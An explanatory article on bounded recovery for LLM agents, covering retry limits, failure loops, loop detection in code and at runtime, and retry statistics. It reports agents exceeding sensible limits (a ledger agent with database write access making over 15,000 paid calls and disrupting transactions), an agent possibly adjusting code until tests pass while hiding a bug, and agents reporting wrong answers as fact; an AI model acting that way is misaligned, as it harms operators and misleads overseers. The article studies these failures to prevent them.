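# Bounded recovery for LLM agents: retry budgets, escalation levels and failure loops

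## Agents, task runners and the ways a run can fail

Bounded recovery limits what an AI agent may do after something goes wrong. It sets how many times the agent may try again, how much it may spend, which measures it may take and in what order, and when it must stop or call a person. These agents are programs that use a large language model (LLM) to choose their actions. They work in many small steps, sometimes for hours and often with nobody watching, so a fault that a person would notice within a minute can waste a whole night and a lot of money.

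### How an agent takes a step

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test by itself. An agent therefore also has a harness, an ordinary program around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists many duties for the harness, including choosing what the model sees, which tools it may call, how to recover from failures and when to stop. The last two matter most for bounded recovery. The harness can enforce a limit on attempts, which is more reliable than a prompt telling the model to stop after three, because the model might not follow it.

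Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is the text the model will read: standing instructions, a list of tools, the task, and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model reads the context and writes either a request for a tool call (for example, "list the files in this folder") or a closing message.
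3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the result to the context, whether that result is useful output or an error message.
4. The harness sends the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call in it.

In Codex, the model retains nothing between steps except what is in the context. Each step adds to the context, and the model has to read all of it at the next step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read text and providers bill for it, the model reads about 10,000 tokens at the tenth step, about 100,000 at the hundredth, and about five million over the hundred steps. Providers can reuse earlier computation when the beginning of the context has not changed. Bolin explains that this makes total computation grow roughly linearly with the number of steps. Without this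 reuse, a failed attempt late in a run takes far more computation than the same attempt near the start. A long run can also fill the context window, the maximum a model can read at once, and Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version.

The stopping condition in step 4 ends the cycle when the model stops calling tools, even if the work is wrong or incomplete.

### What a task runner adds

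A person watching an agent does much of the recovery, by interrupting a pointless series of steps or pasting in a missing password, but this does not scale very far. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* that most engineers at OpenAI could comfortably manage three to five agent sessions at a time. With more, they lost track of which session was doing what.

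Kotliarskyi and colleagues built Symphony, a task runner, which is a harness that takes tasks from a queue and runs agents on them without a person watching. Symphony checks a team's issue tracker every 30 seconds by default, creates a separate workspace for each open issue and runs up to ten agents at once. If an agent shows no activity for five minutes, Symphony kills it and schedules another attempt. People review the results. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that they could no longer correct an agent midway, and that sometimes the result was not at all what they wanted. Running many agents at once also means that one broken server can stop ten runs in the same minute.

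Suppose a software team leaves thirty issues in such a queue every evening. For each issue an agent reads the report, writes a plan, installs the packages that the code depends on, edits the code, runs the tests and proposes a change for someone to review in the morning. One night three of the runs hit trouble:

- The server that supplies the packages does not answer in time.
- The credential that gives access to the company's private code library expires at midnight, and the library refuses the agent's next request.
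- A customer has reported wrong totals on invoices, and the agent plans to edit the module that prints invoices, although the mistake is in the module that calculates discounts.

### Sorting failures by what would cure them

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classifies agent failures by where they arise: in the model's reasoning, in the control of the run, or in the execution of an action. This suits a developer who wants to build a better agent. During a run, however, the harness only has to determine what to do next, and for that it is more useful to classify failures by what would have to change before the step could succeed.

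Programmers have long sorted errors by their remedy. gRPC's *Status Codes*, part of a widely used standard for calls between programs on different machines, tells developers how to choose between three error codes on this basis. One code means that the caller can repeat just the failed call, another that it should restart a larger sequence of operations, and the third that it should not try again until the state of the system has changed. For agents, sorting failures into five kinds provides most of the information needed for later decisions.

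A **transient failure** needs only time. The package server was busy, and the same request may succeed ten seconds later.

To fix a **malformed call**, the model has to write a different one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, cites a list of recurring errors that includes invented function names, wrong argument names, and arguments of the wrong type or value. Models can often correct these errors themselves if they see the error message. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a change to the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting models to tools), gives the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. Under the older rules, the error message could go to the surrounding program and never reach the model, and the coding tool Cursor would then send the same bad date three times.

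A **missing permission** has to be fixed outside the agent. The AWS guidance *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* puts authentication errors, permission denials and invalid inputs into a single non-retryable class. That is enough to decide whether to repeat the call unchanged, but too coarse to decide what to do instead, because a model can rewrite an invalid input but can't renew an expired credential by rewording the call.

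A **wrong plan** is harder to detect because every step in it may succeed. In the invoice run, the agent opens, edits and saves the printing module without an error, but the tests on invoice totals still fail. No error message shows that the agent is working in the wrong module, so the harness cannot distinguish this failure from a defect in the latest edit.

The last type of failure is **wrong output that raises no error**, or silent failure. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, adopts the criterion that the output has a valid form, is wrong, and triggers no exception. In an example from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Across four models, none among the strongest of late 2026, between 6% and 26% of runs with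 a planted fault ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact.

Code written by an agent can pass automated tests and still be wrong. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed agent-written changes that had passed automated tests. They would have merged only about half, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected changes by human programmers. Some rejections were about style, but some of the changes did not fix the issue. The figure is not a current failure rate, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to the reviews.

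A silent failure can also be transient or permanent. *When Tools Fail* (2026), a recovery benchmark, combines the two distinctions by testing errors that are explicit or implicit, and transient or permanent. A sensor that returns one bad reading needs a different fix from one that always returns bad readings, but in both cases recovery cannot begin until a check detects the problem. A check of this kind, whether done by code or by a model, is called a verifier.

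Error messages don't always show why a request failed, so the harness usually has to act without knowing the cause. The same timeout can come from a server that is busy for two seconds or one that is down for days. "Not found" may mean that the model misspelled a file name, but gRPC also allows that code when a server denies a request to a whole class of users, so a missing permission can look like a missing file.

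### Four responses

The possible responses differ in how much of the run they leave alone.

| Response | What changes | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Nothing but the timing | The step, the plan and all finished work | The failed result |
| Repair | One step: its arguments, tool, credentials or code | The plan and the results of other steps | The failed version of that step |
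| Replan | The plan, or what remains of it | The task, and any finished work the new plan can use | The remaining steps, and often work done under the old plan |
| Hand-over | Who does the work | A record of the task's state, for a person to read | The rest of the automatic run |

Some papers, including Wei's *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), call a repair a "patch". Wei limits the term in the same way, to a change in the configuration of one step that leaves the plan's structure unchanged.

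In the overnight runner, a retry is the natural response to the package-server timeout. The expired credential needs a repair if the harness is authorized to fetch a new one, and a hand-over otherwise. The invoice task needs a new plan.

Mismatches cause different kinds of harm. Replanning after a timeout discards a sound plan and requires a new one, which may be worse. Repairing the invoice task step by step is more dangerous, since a persistent agent might eventually adjust the printing module until the totals in the tests come out right, hiding the fact that the discount calculation is still broken.

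How much work a replan or hand-over can keep depends on what the runner saved beforehand. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* warns that a long workflow without separate stages loses all its progress when it fails near the end. The entries in the table's third column therefore depend partly on how the system is built. For example, an agent that saved its diagnosis of the invoice problem separately can drop the bad edits and keep the diagnosis, if the diagnosis was sound.

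### Why ordinary retry practice does not carry over unchanged

Ordinary software has well-tested ways of handling failures, such as waiting longer before each retry and giving up after a fixed number of attempts. These methods still work when the harness retries a tool call without involving the model. If the harness requests the same package three times and shows the model only the final outcome, the retries work as they would in any other program that downloads files. Difficulties begin when the model takes part in the retry.

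A model can give different outputs for the same input, partly by design. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and setting it to zero should in theory remove that chance. But *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which collected 60,000 agent runs on coding tasks, found that the share of tasks solved still varied between repetitions with identical settings and a temperature of zero. So a step that failed may succeed when retried, and one that worked may later fail, even if nothing outside the model has changed. A harness therefore has less reason to assume that repeating a request will produce the same result.

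Repetition can also do harm. According to the gRPC documentation, a caller may receive a timeout error even though the operation succeeded, because the reply came too late. If the overnight agent submits a proposed change, gets a timeout and submits again, the reviewers may find two proposals. Programmers guard against this by making operations idempotent, so that carrying them out twice has the same effect as once. Agents can more easily defeat this safeguard by accident, because the model may word or name its second submission differently, and a check for exact duplicates will then let it through.

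An agent's error messages go into its context and become part of the input to the next step, so a retry starts from a different state than the previous attempt. A download program usually starts its tenth attempt in the same state as its first and never reads the error messages in its log. In the flight-booking example, the model needs the error message to correct the date. But Wei warns that a history of mistaken reasoning may corrupt the steps that follow.

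### Two opposite errors

Bounded recovery tries to avoid both endless retrying and giving up too early. An overnight agent with no effective limit could keep sending its expired credential to the code library until the team arrives for work. This is a failure loop, a series of steps after a failure that use up resources without making progress, with no limit to stop them. Another agent might give up after a single timeout and report that the packages are unavailable, when a second request would have succeeded.

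Both errors occur in practice. *Diagnosing with Insights* has separate categories for step loops and premature termination, and *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, describes a case in which agents treated one "not found" result as final. Wei, who surveyed 70 open-source agent projects, reports that simple agent loops commonly had no formal bound on recovery, which led some to retry endlessly and others to abandon a working approach needlessly. This is Wei's impression from reading code and issue reports, not a count of cases.

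Stopping a run too soon is probably easier to overlook than retrying endlessly, which shows up on the bill. The stopped run costs little and leaves a tidy record, and the issue looks harder than it was.

A single limit on attempts cannot prevent both wasted retries and the loss of tasks that could have recovered. If the team allows one retry, the runner wastes almost nothing on the expired credential but loses every task that hits a ten-minute outage. If it allows fifty, with pauses between them, most of those tasks survive the outage, but the expired credential uses up all fifty attempts. To reduce both errors, the harness needs some evidence about which kind of failure has occurred.

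## What a failure loop is and how it is detected

An agent is in a failure loop when four conditions hold together: its steps follow a failure, they repeat in a way that uses resources or has effects outside the run (such as another email to a customer), they make no progress, and no effective limit stops them. The overnight agent is not yet in a failure loop when the code library rejects its expired credential, or when it tries once more.

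Progress has to include learning, so a failed attempt counts as progress if it rules out an explanation that was still open, even though the task is no nearer to completion. When the credential is refused a second time, the agent may learn that the first refusal was not a chance failure, but by the tenth refusal it learns nothing new.

A limit is effective if it applies to the steps that repeat and stops them before the wasted spending exceeds the value of the task. If each step costs ten cents, a limit of 5,000 steps allows $500 of spending, which is little protection for a task worth $20.

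Wei uses "failure loop" more narrowly, for a model that keeps replanning without making progress. Such a run also meets the four conditions, but it is hard to spot because each new plan looks like a new approach.

### Activity that resembles a loop

Most repetition in an agent's work is healthy. For example, a coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. It repeats the same commands after each failure, but the number of failing tests falls from twelve to nine to four.

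Slow progress is harder to tell apart from a loop. Suppose the count stays at twelve for six rounds while the agent narrows the fault from the whole discount module to a single function. Anyone who looks only at the test results will conclude that the agent is stuck. Sometimes nobody can tell during the run whether the agent is stuck, because a run that has achieved nothing in twenty steps may find the answer on the twenty-first. Any detector that acts during a run can therefore be wrong.

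Polling means repeatedly checking whether a process has finished, such as a long build that turns source code into a working program. At first no failure has occurred, and the progress happens outside the agent, but polling can become a failure loop. If the build server crashes overnight and its status page still shows "running", the agent may keep checking until the team arrives in the morning.

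Two agents can also undo each other's work. One sorts the import lines at the top of a file because the style guide requires it, and the other restores the old order because a test depends on it. Every edit succeeds, and each agent makes progress by its own measure. Programmers call this a livelock, in which processes keep reacting to one another without making overall progress. A livelock can cost as much to run as a failure loop, and a step limit would end both. But no failure triggers it, and better recovery in either agent would not fix it. Somebody has to decide whether the style guide or the test takes priority.

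### Missing limits and limits that act too late

A run can lack an effective limit for two reasons. The first is a structural loop, in which no limit covers the steps that repeat. For example, a harness might keep prompting the model for a plan until the plan has a valid format, with no cap on the number of requests. This defect is in the code from the start, so a reviewer can find it without running the harness.

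In a behavioural loop, a limit exists but stops the agent too late. The overnight agent may have a limit of 500 steps and spend 480 of them on the same fruitless search. The program has no obvious mistake, since another task might need all 500 steps. The problem is visible only in the record of the run, so detecting it requires checking that record while the agent works.

### Finding structural loops in source code

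*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a program that looks for structural loops in Python code without running it. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", the paper's term for a path along which model calls, tool calls or whole agent runs can repeat without an effective stopping condition. The term is broader than "failure loop" because the repetition need not begin with a failure. It also describes what the code allows, which may never happen in a run.

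Their main example comes from bisheng, an open-source agent project. One function in it handles requests to models from the company Moonshot, and it works like this:

1. The function sends the list of messages so far to the model.
2. The reply comes back with a finish reason, a short label for why the model stopped writing. One possible label means that the model wants to use a tool.
3. If the model has asked for a web search, the function adds the request and a tool message to the list.
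4. If the label was a tool request, or if there was no label, the function goes back to step 1. Any other label ends the loop.

Only the model can end the loop, and it presumably does so after a search or two in most cases. The function does not count rounds or measure time, and the list of messages grows with every search. The `break` statement ends only the inner loop, which goes through the tool requests in one reply. If the model requests only a tool other than web search, the outer loop sends it the same messages again, with no explanation of what went wrong.

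The function is inside a wrapper that the rest of the program treats as a single model call. A twenty-step limit on the surrounding agent would not help, because the step counter cannot advance until the call returns.

#### A common representation

The same loop can take many forms. A developer may write a `while` statement, draw an arrow from a tool back to the model in a workflow graph, or set two agents talking to each other. Searching the code for `while` would miss the graph and the conversation. IAL-Scan therefore translates code written for any of eight agent frameworks (libraries of ready-made parts for building agents) into one vocabulary, which Hou and colleagues call Agent IR, for "intermediate representation". Its main elements describe what each piece of code does in the loop:

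| Element | In the bisheng function | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Controller: decides whether to go round again | The test of the finish reason | A routing rule in a workflow graph, or the condition that ends a chat between agents |
| Invocation: does the costly work | The call to the model | A tool call or the start of another agent |
| State update: carries something into the next round | Adding to the list of messages | Adding to a chat history or a workflow's stored state |
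| Bound: limits the repetition | None | A maximum number of turns or iterations, or a timeout |

#### A graph of feedback paths

IAL-Scan builds a graph from these elements. The nodes are controllers, costly invocations, growing state and the functions or workflows that contain them. An edge connects one node to another if execution can pass from the first to the second, even if only through a framework, as when the framework dispatches a tool that the developer registered in a different file.

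IAL-Scan then searches for strongly connected components. These are groups of nodes in which a path leads from every node to every other, so any cycle in the graph lies inside one. It ignores exits and bounds at this stage because it is only checking whether repetition is possible. It keeps a cycle only if an agent can reach it and it contains agent actions, costly calls or growing state. It discards ordinary program loops, such as those that read a long list page by page.

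#### The test of coverage

For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan identifies what controls whether it continues: a fixed rule, the model's output, a tool's result, an error, or something outside the program. In bisheng, the model's output controls this, so IAL-Scan records the exit but does not count it as a bound.

A limit must also cover the path that repeats. Hou and colleagues describe an evaluator that sends an agent's work back for another attempt. If the agent's turn limit applies to each attempt separately, a hundred rejected attempts of ten turns each add up to a thousand turns without exceeding the limit.

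IAL-Scan reports a cycle when it is part of the agent's operation, repeats resource-intensive work or makes stored state grow, and has no applicable limit. A framework's default limit counts. This rule is reasonable for finding structural loops, but a program that passes the test can still waste hundreds of steps without reaching the default limit.

### Results from 6,549 repositories

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public code repositories, each containing a Python application built on one of the eight frameworks. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 language model then filtered out those it classified as harmless, leaving 74 findings. Two of the researchers read the code for each finding and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. Precision, the share of findings that were correct, was therefore 91.9%.

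All six false alarms involved a real cycle that had a limit, but IAL-Scan had failed to connect the two. In one, the developer had relied on a framework's default limit of three iterations.

Three patterns account for 47 of the 68 confirmed cases (the match with the number of projects is a coincidence):

- Retries without a limit: 17 cases.
- Repeated tool calls without a limit: 16 cases.
- Conversations between agents without a limit on turns: 14 cases.

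The retry pattern is closest to a failure loop in the strict sense. In LiteRAG, one of the affected projects, the program requests a plan from a model and tries to parse the answer. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and requests another plan. It also requests another if the plan parses but the program rejects it. If the model kept producing malformed plans, the program would run indefinitely, with little record of why.

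Even experienced developers make the mistake of leaving retries unlimited. NVIDIA's published example of a virtual assistant handles empty replies sensibly, by adding the message "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again, but it doesn't limit how often this can happen.

#### Why the figures do not measure prevalence

Precision measures how far a developer can trust an alarm. Estimating what share of agent projects can loop forever also requires recall, the share of all real cases that the method finds. IAL-Scan's recall is unknown, so 47 out of 6,549, or 0.7%, is not a reliable estimate.

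To look for loops that IAL-Scan had missed, Hou and colleagues examined the code with two other methods, a coding agent and a series of direct questions to a model. They reviewed 239 additional places that these methods flagged and found seven real loops. But they checked only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not the other 6,285. The check of those 264 was also incomplete, because the coding agent hit its three-minute limit or an error in 75 projects and the direct questioning covered only 12,958 of 34,634 Python files.

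The filtering step adds uncertainty. In two repeat runs on the same 340 candidates, GPT-5.5 kept 64 and then 60 of the 68 cases confirmed by manual review. The first run may well have discarded other real cases, which the manual review would have missed because it covered only the findings that the model had kept.

Hou and colleagues also exclude runs that make no progress for reasons the code does not reveal, so the count contains no behavioural loops. All of this suggests that 0.7% underestimates the share of projects with some kind of looping defect. It could overestimate the share that have actually looped, because a defect was "confirmed" if two people read the code and agreed that repetition had no strong bound, whether or not anyone had seen the program get stuck in a loop.

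The study is much better evidence that such defects exist in real code, across all eight frameworks, even though the frameworks include limits developers could have used. It also suggests that general code review by a model could not fully replace IAL-Scan at the time. The coding agent, also running on GPT-5.5, found 50 of the 68 cases and used more than thirty times as many tokens per project. That comparison favours IAL-Scan because the list of 68 came from its own findings. Stronger models have also appeared since then.

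#### An informal comparison of designs

Wei also compares projects by how they organise their work. In 42 of the 70 projects, the model chooses one step after another in a simple cycle. Wei reports that failure loops were common among projects that arrange the work as a graph or flow, and rare among those built as state machines. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed list of states, such as "running tests" or "waiting for review", and moves between them only along transitions the developer has listed.

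A plausible reason for the difference is that a developer who has to list every transition must decide what follows a failed test, while a flexible graph can leave that decision to the model. But even a state machine can still go from "edit" to "test" and back forever if no transition depends on a count.

Wei calls these findings qualitative observations and presents the paper as a design proposal without experiments. The projects also differ in purpose, so the state machines may have handled easier or more predictable tasks. LangGraph, a graph framework, and AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, accounted for 45 of the 68 cases that IAL-Scan found. This partly fits Wei's impression, but both frameworks may just be common in the collection.

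### Detecting loops during a run

Reading the code cannot reveal that an agent with a perfectly good limit is wasting its first 480 steps. For that, the harness has to examine the run as it happens. It already records every tool call and every result, and four simple rules can use that record:

- **Identical calls.** The agent calls the same tool with the same arguments several times in a row.
- **Repeated errors.** Several results in a row contain the same error, even if the calls differ. The harness should first remove details such as times and request numbers, which make equal errors look different.
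- **Alternating pairs.** The agent switches between two calls, A, B, A, B, so that each call matches the one two steps earlier. The rule for identical calls misses this, because no two neighbouring calls are the same.
- **Unchanged state.** After every step the harness computes a hash of the working files, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the contents change. If the hash stays the same for many steps, the agent has altered nothing.

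Each rule needs a threshold. Suppose the team with the overnight runner chooses five identical calls, three identical errors, three rounds of alternation, and twenty steps without a file change. These numbers are illustrative, but any others would have the same problems in the following two cases.

In one case, an agent starts a healthy build that takes forty minutes and checks its status once a minute. In the other, the agent working on the invoice problem searches the code for the place where discounts are rounded. The programmers called discounts "rebates", so every search for "discount rounding", "round discounted price" or "discount decimal places" returns nothing. The agent changes the wording each time but never tries "rebate".

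| Rule | Healthy build, checked every minute | Fruitless search, reworded each time |
|---|---|---|
| Five identical calls | False alarm at the fifth check | No alarm |
| Three equal errors | No alarm, unless the tool returns "not ready" as an error | No alarm, unless an empty result counts as an error |
| Three rounds of alternation | False alarm if the agent alternates between "wait" and "check status" | No alarm |
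| Twenty steps with unchanged files | False alarm if the build runs on another machine | Alarm at the twentieth search |

The rule for identical calls stops the agent that is waiting properly and misses the one that is stuck. Comparing the results as well as the calls helps if the status tool returns "312 of 900 files compiled", since the number changes between checks. If the tool returns only "running", the results are identical too, and the rule still stops the waiting agent.

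Polling is easier to fix by changing the tool. The harness can offer a single call that checks the build repeatedly and returns when it has finished or a deadline has passed. The model then makes one call instead of forty, which also costs less and leaves no repetition for the detector to flag. The deadline ends the wait if the server has crashed but still shows "running".

For the search, the harness could ignore word order and word endings when it compares calls. That would match "discount rounding" with "rounding discounts" but not with "discount decimal places". Counting empty results as errors would catch the search after three attempts, but three failed searches are normal when someone explores unfamiliar code.

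The state rule catches the fruitless search because the working files stay unchanged, but for the same reason it also reacts to any long period of reading. An agent that reads twenty files to understand a bug before editing anything may be doing the right thing. The harness could expand the state it tracks to include what the agent has seen, for example by counting files that the agent opens for the first time. The rule would then still catch repeated empty searches, but reading new files would count as a change.

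The hash can also cover too much. If it includes a log file to which the harness adds a line at every step, the hash will always change and the rule will never fire. The same happens if it includes the log of a build that has hung but keeps writing "waiting".

The state rule would also miss the two agents that keep reordering import lines, since every edit changes the file. The harness can detect them by storing earlier hashes and checking whether the files return to a previous state. One return is not enough to indicate a loop, because an agent that undoes a bad edit produces the same pattern, but five returns to the same two states are much stronger evidence.

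A harness can also have a second model read about the last thirty steps and judge whether the run is making progress. A model can recognise that ten differently worded searches have the same aim, which text comparison can't do reliably. But it can also mistake slow, productive work for a loop, and it makes every run it examines more expensive.

If real loops are rare, even a fairly accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms. For example, if 20 of 1,000 runs are looping, a detector that catches 90% of loops and wrongly flags 5% of healthy runs will flag 18 loops and 49 healthy runs, so only about 27% of its alarms are correct. A harness that kills every flagged run would end 49 healthy runs to stop 18 loops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a loop does, which varies enormously.

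### The $50,000 ledger incident

One of the more expensive cases happened at a global financial-services company. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, describes it in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) took her headline from the case, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026) retells the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, published on the website of a company that runs its own agents.

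The company had assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and let it read and write directly to its billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value and called a formatting tool to handle the record. When the tool failed, the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction. With no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 expensive calls to paid services in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges, and disrupted live business transactions.

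The incident meets all four conditions for a failure loop: the calls followed a failed tool, each one cost money, the agent kept trying the same correction, and nothing stopped it in time. On average the agent made at least four calls a second, at about $3.30 each, and spent more than $800 a minute.

That speed hints at how the loop worked. If these were model calls, a single chain of them would hardly reach four a second, because each call has to wait for the previous answer, and a call costing several dollars usually involves a lot of text. Churchill describes the loop as recursive, so the agent may have started new lines of reasoning from within old ones, with many running at once. If this inference is right, a detector that counts repetitions separately for each line of reasoning could find only two or three in any of them while the total ran into thousands, so the harness would have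 to count across the whole run.

Churchill's account is second-hand and does not describe the individual calls, so it is partly guesswork which of the four rules would have fired. If the formatting tool kept returning the same error, the rule for repeated errors would have caught the loop within seconds. The rule for identical calls might have missed it, because an agent that tries to force a correction probably varies its attempts. The state rule could also have failed, because an agent with write access that disrupts transactions may be changing the database constantly, and each harmful change would alter the database hash and so count as activity.

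A spending alert would almost certainly have come too late. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, the activity log records a call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later (InfoQ, 2026). The ledger agent ran up its bill in less than an hour. An alert based on the activity log would have come sooner, but at $800 a minute even a five-minute delay costs $4,000.

Churchill argues for a check before each paid call, and imagines a cap on the rate of calls that stops the agent at call 200. At the average price per call, the company would have lost about $670. The cap's great advantage over the four rules is that it does not need to detect a loop. It might not have protected the transactions, however, because an agent with write access can do damage well before its 200th call. To protect them, Churchill recommends that the agent only propose corrections to the ledger, and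 that a person or a second check apply them.

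## When another attempt is worth making

The usual case for a retry is that the step failed, it might work next time, and trying again is cheap. This reasoning depends on four premises:

- The failure may be transient.
- Attempts are independent, so one failure does not make the next more likely.
- The harness can recognise a success.
- Repeating the step does no harm.

All four are plausible for the overnight agent whose package server timed out, if it waits a little before retrying. They are much less plausible for an agent that has written a faulty program or sent a payment.

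### What independence would predict

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 87.5% after three attempts and 99.9% after ten. Persistence looks very attractive under this assumption, because an agent that has failed a hundred times has the same chance on its next attempt as one that has never tried.

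Real agents gain far less from retries than the formula for independent attempts predicts. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of twenty programming requests, in which each request builds on the code left by the previous one. Each agent attempted every chain eight times, starting from the beginning each time. The agent running on GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2% of chains per attempt on average, so the formula predicts 99.8% within eight attempts, but it completed 63.9%. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites a similar gap for USEagent, a coding agent that solved 33.2% of its tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, compared with a predicted 86.7%.

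Each of these attempts started afresh, so the gap cannot come from the record of an earlier failure, which is a further source of dependence when attempts share a context. The gap probably arises because some tasks are much harder than others for a given agent. *Bank-World* (2026) reports that, in a test on 25 banking tasks, an Opus model passed six tasks in all eight attempts and eight tasks in none. Retries could make a difference only for the other eleven.

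An average success rate doesn't show whether retrying will help. If an agent always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 50% after one attempt and still 50% after ten. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share a hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task, the chance of at least one success is at most what it would be for independent attempts with the same average success rate. *UpSkill* (2026) offers a rough correction that treats *k* attempts as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. At a correlation of 0.5, eight attempts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than two.

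### Each failure is evidence

The same effect occurs within a single task when a step fails for a reason the harness hasn't identified. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of failures are transient and 40% are persistent, and that a retry fixes a transient failure 80% of the time and a persistent one 2% of the time.

Out of 1,000 failures, 600 are transient and 400 persistent. The first retry fixes 480 of the transient failures and 8 of the persistent ones, or 48.8% of the total. That leaves 120 transient failures and 392 persistent ones. Because most of the remaining failures are persistent, the second retry fixes only about 104 of the 512.

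| Retry | Chance beforehand that the failure is transient | Chance that this retry succeeds | Share cured so far | Share cured if every retry had a 48.8% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 20.3% | 59.2% | 73.8% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 6.6% | 61.9% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 63.0% | 93.1% |

The server and the credential are the same in the last row as in the first. Most of the transient failures have cleared by then, so a step that has failed four times very probably has a persistent fault.

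Whether a retry is worth making depends on its cost. Suppose finishing the task automatically is worth $20 more than handing it to a person. If a retry costs $2, it is worth making only if its chance of success is above 10%. In that case, the team should allow two retries. If a retry costs 50 cents, the threshold drops to 2.5% and the team should allow four, so cutting the cost by three quarters justifies only two more retries. Because the chance of success falls with each retry, once a retry isn't worth its cost, no later one will be unless something changes.

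The right limit also depends on the mix of transient and other failures, which can shift quickly. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses records from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send in a given period, caused 60% of failed model calls in February 2026 and almost a third in March. These figures leave out other transient errors. If the transient share in the example fell from 60% to 30%, the first retry would succeed 25.4% of the time and the second 8.3%, so the team paying $2 per retry should stop after one.

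Some direct evidence supports small retry limits. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found that, for a coding model with seven billion parameters, four attempts achieved 83% of the improvement that fifty achieved, and eight achieved 93%. The model is small by current standards, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to stronger ones.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which an agent using Grok 4.6 had to report the status of one order. The agent asked the customer for a PIN it did not need, then submitted that PIN 18 times, although the login tool rejected it every time. During the loop, the agent looked up the order and learned that it had been delivered, but it never reported this, and the run ended at its ten-minute limit. The harness could have lowered its estimate of the odds of success after the first failure, because the error code already indicated a refusal.

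### Changing something between attempts

As the share of failures that are persistent grows, repairing the step becomes more attractive than repeating it. Suppose a repair cures half of all persistent failures and works as well as a plain retry on transient ones. Before the first retry, a repair has a 68.0% chance of success and a plain retry has 48.8%. After one failed retry, the chances are 57.0% and 20.3%, so the repair's advantage grows from 19 points to 37. However, a repair usually needs another model call and can damage a step that was sound, which is a reason to try one plain retry first when transient failures are common.

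The change between attempts has to affect the cause of the failure. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with two models, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, by telling the agent after each faulty submission only that verification had failed. The agents repaired about 30% of their mistakes in the first round and 54–59% within eight rounds, and no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. Telling the agent once which tests had failed achieved about as much as three rounds of telling it only that verification had failed.

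Switching to another model may help less than a team expects. On the first attempt, all ten agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested failed on the same 16% of chains. Stronger models mostly solved more of the hard requests, and there was little sign that different models had different weaknesses.

### Waiting between attempts

Five requests within two seconds will probably all meet the same outage, so they provide little more than one attempt.

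Exponential backoff spaces them out by doubling the wait after each failure, up to a cap. Programmers usually add random variation, called jitter. In a common version, the harness picks the wait before retry *k* at random between zero and

min(*cap*, *b* × 2^(*k* − 1))

With *b* at one second, the longest possible waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 seconds and so on. If a broken server stops ten agents at the same moment, the random part keeps them from all retrying together, which might overload the server again. Datadog warns that retries after a rate limit can turn a brief shortage into a lasting failure.

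The cap and the retry limit have to fit the outages the team wants to survive. With a cap of one minute, the random waits take about 25 retries on average to add up to ten minutes, but with a cap of ten minutes, 11 retries are enough. If the waits are long, a small retry limit can be enough for a long outage, which suits an overnight runner better than an agent with a customer waiting. If the server's error message says how long to wait, the harness should wait at least that long.

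Backoff helps only with transient failures, such as rate limits, dropped connections and short outages. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of extra machinery around agents, lists missing file paths and commands that keep exiting with an error among the cases where retries only use up the budget. It also lists unavailable providers, but an outage is transient if the run can wait for it to end. A run that has until morning can retry after a twenty-minute outage, while a ten-minute run has to treat the same outage as persistent.

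### Recognising a success

The formula counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, but a harness benefits only if it can identify the correct attempt. Cuadron and Gupta graded the chains with hidden tests that a task runner would not have, so even the 63.9% depends on a better check than most teams can apply.

The ten models also reviewed finished code, and their verdicts were right 53% of the time. The lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of wrong implementations, and the strict reviewers rejected 41–58% of correct ones.

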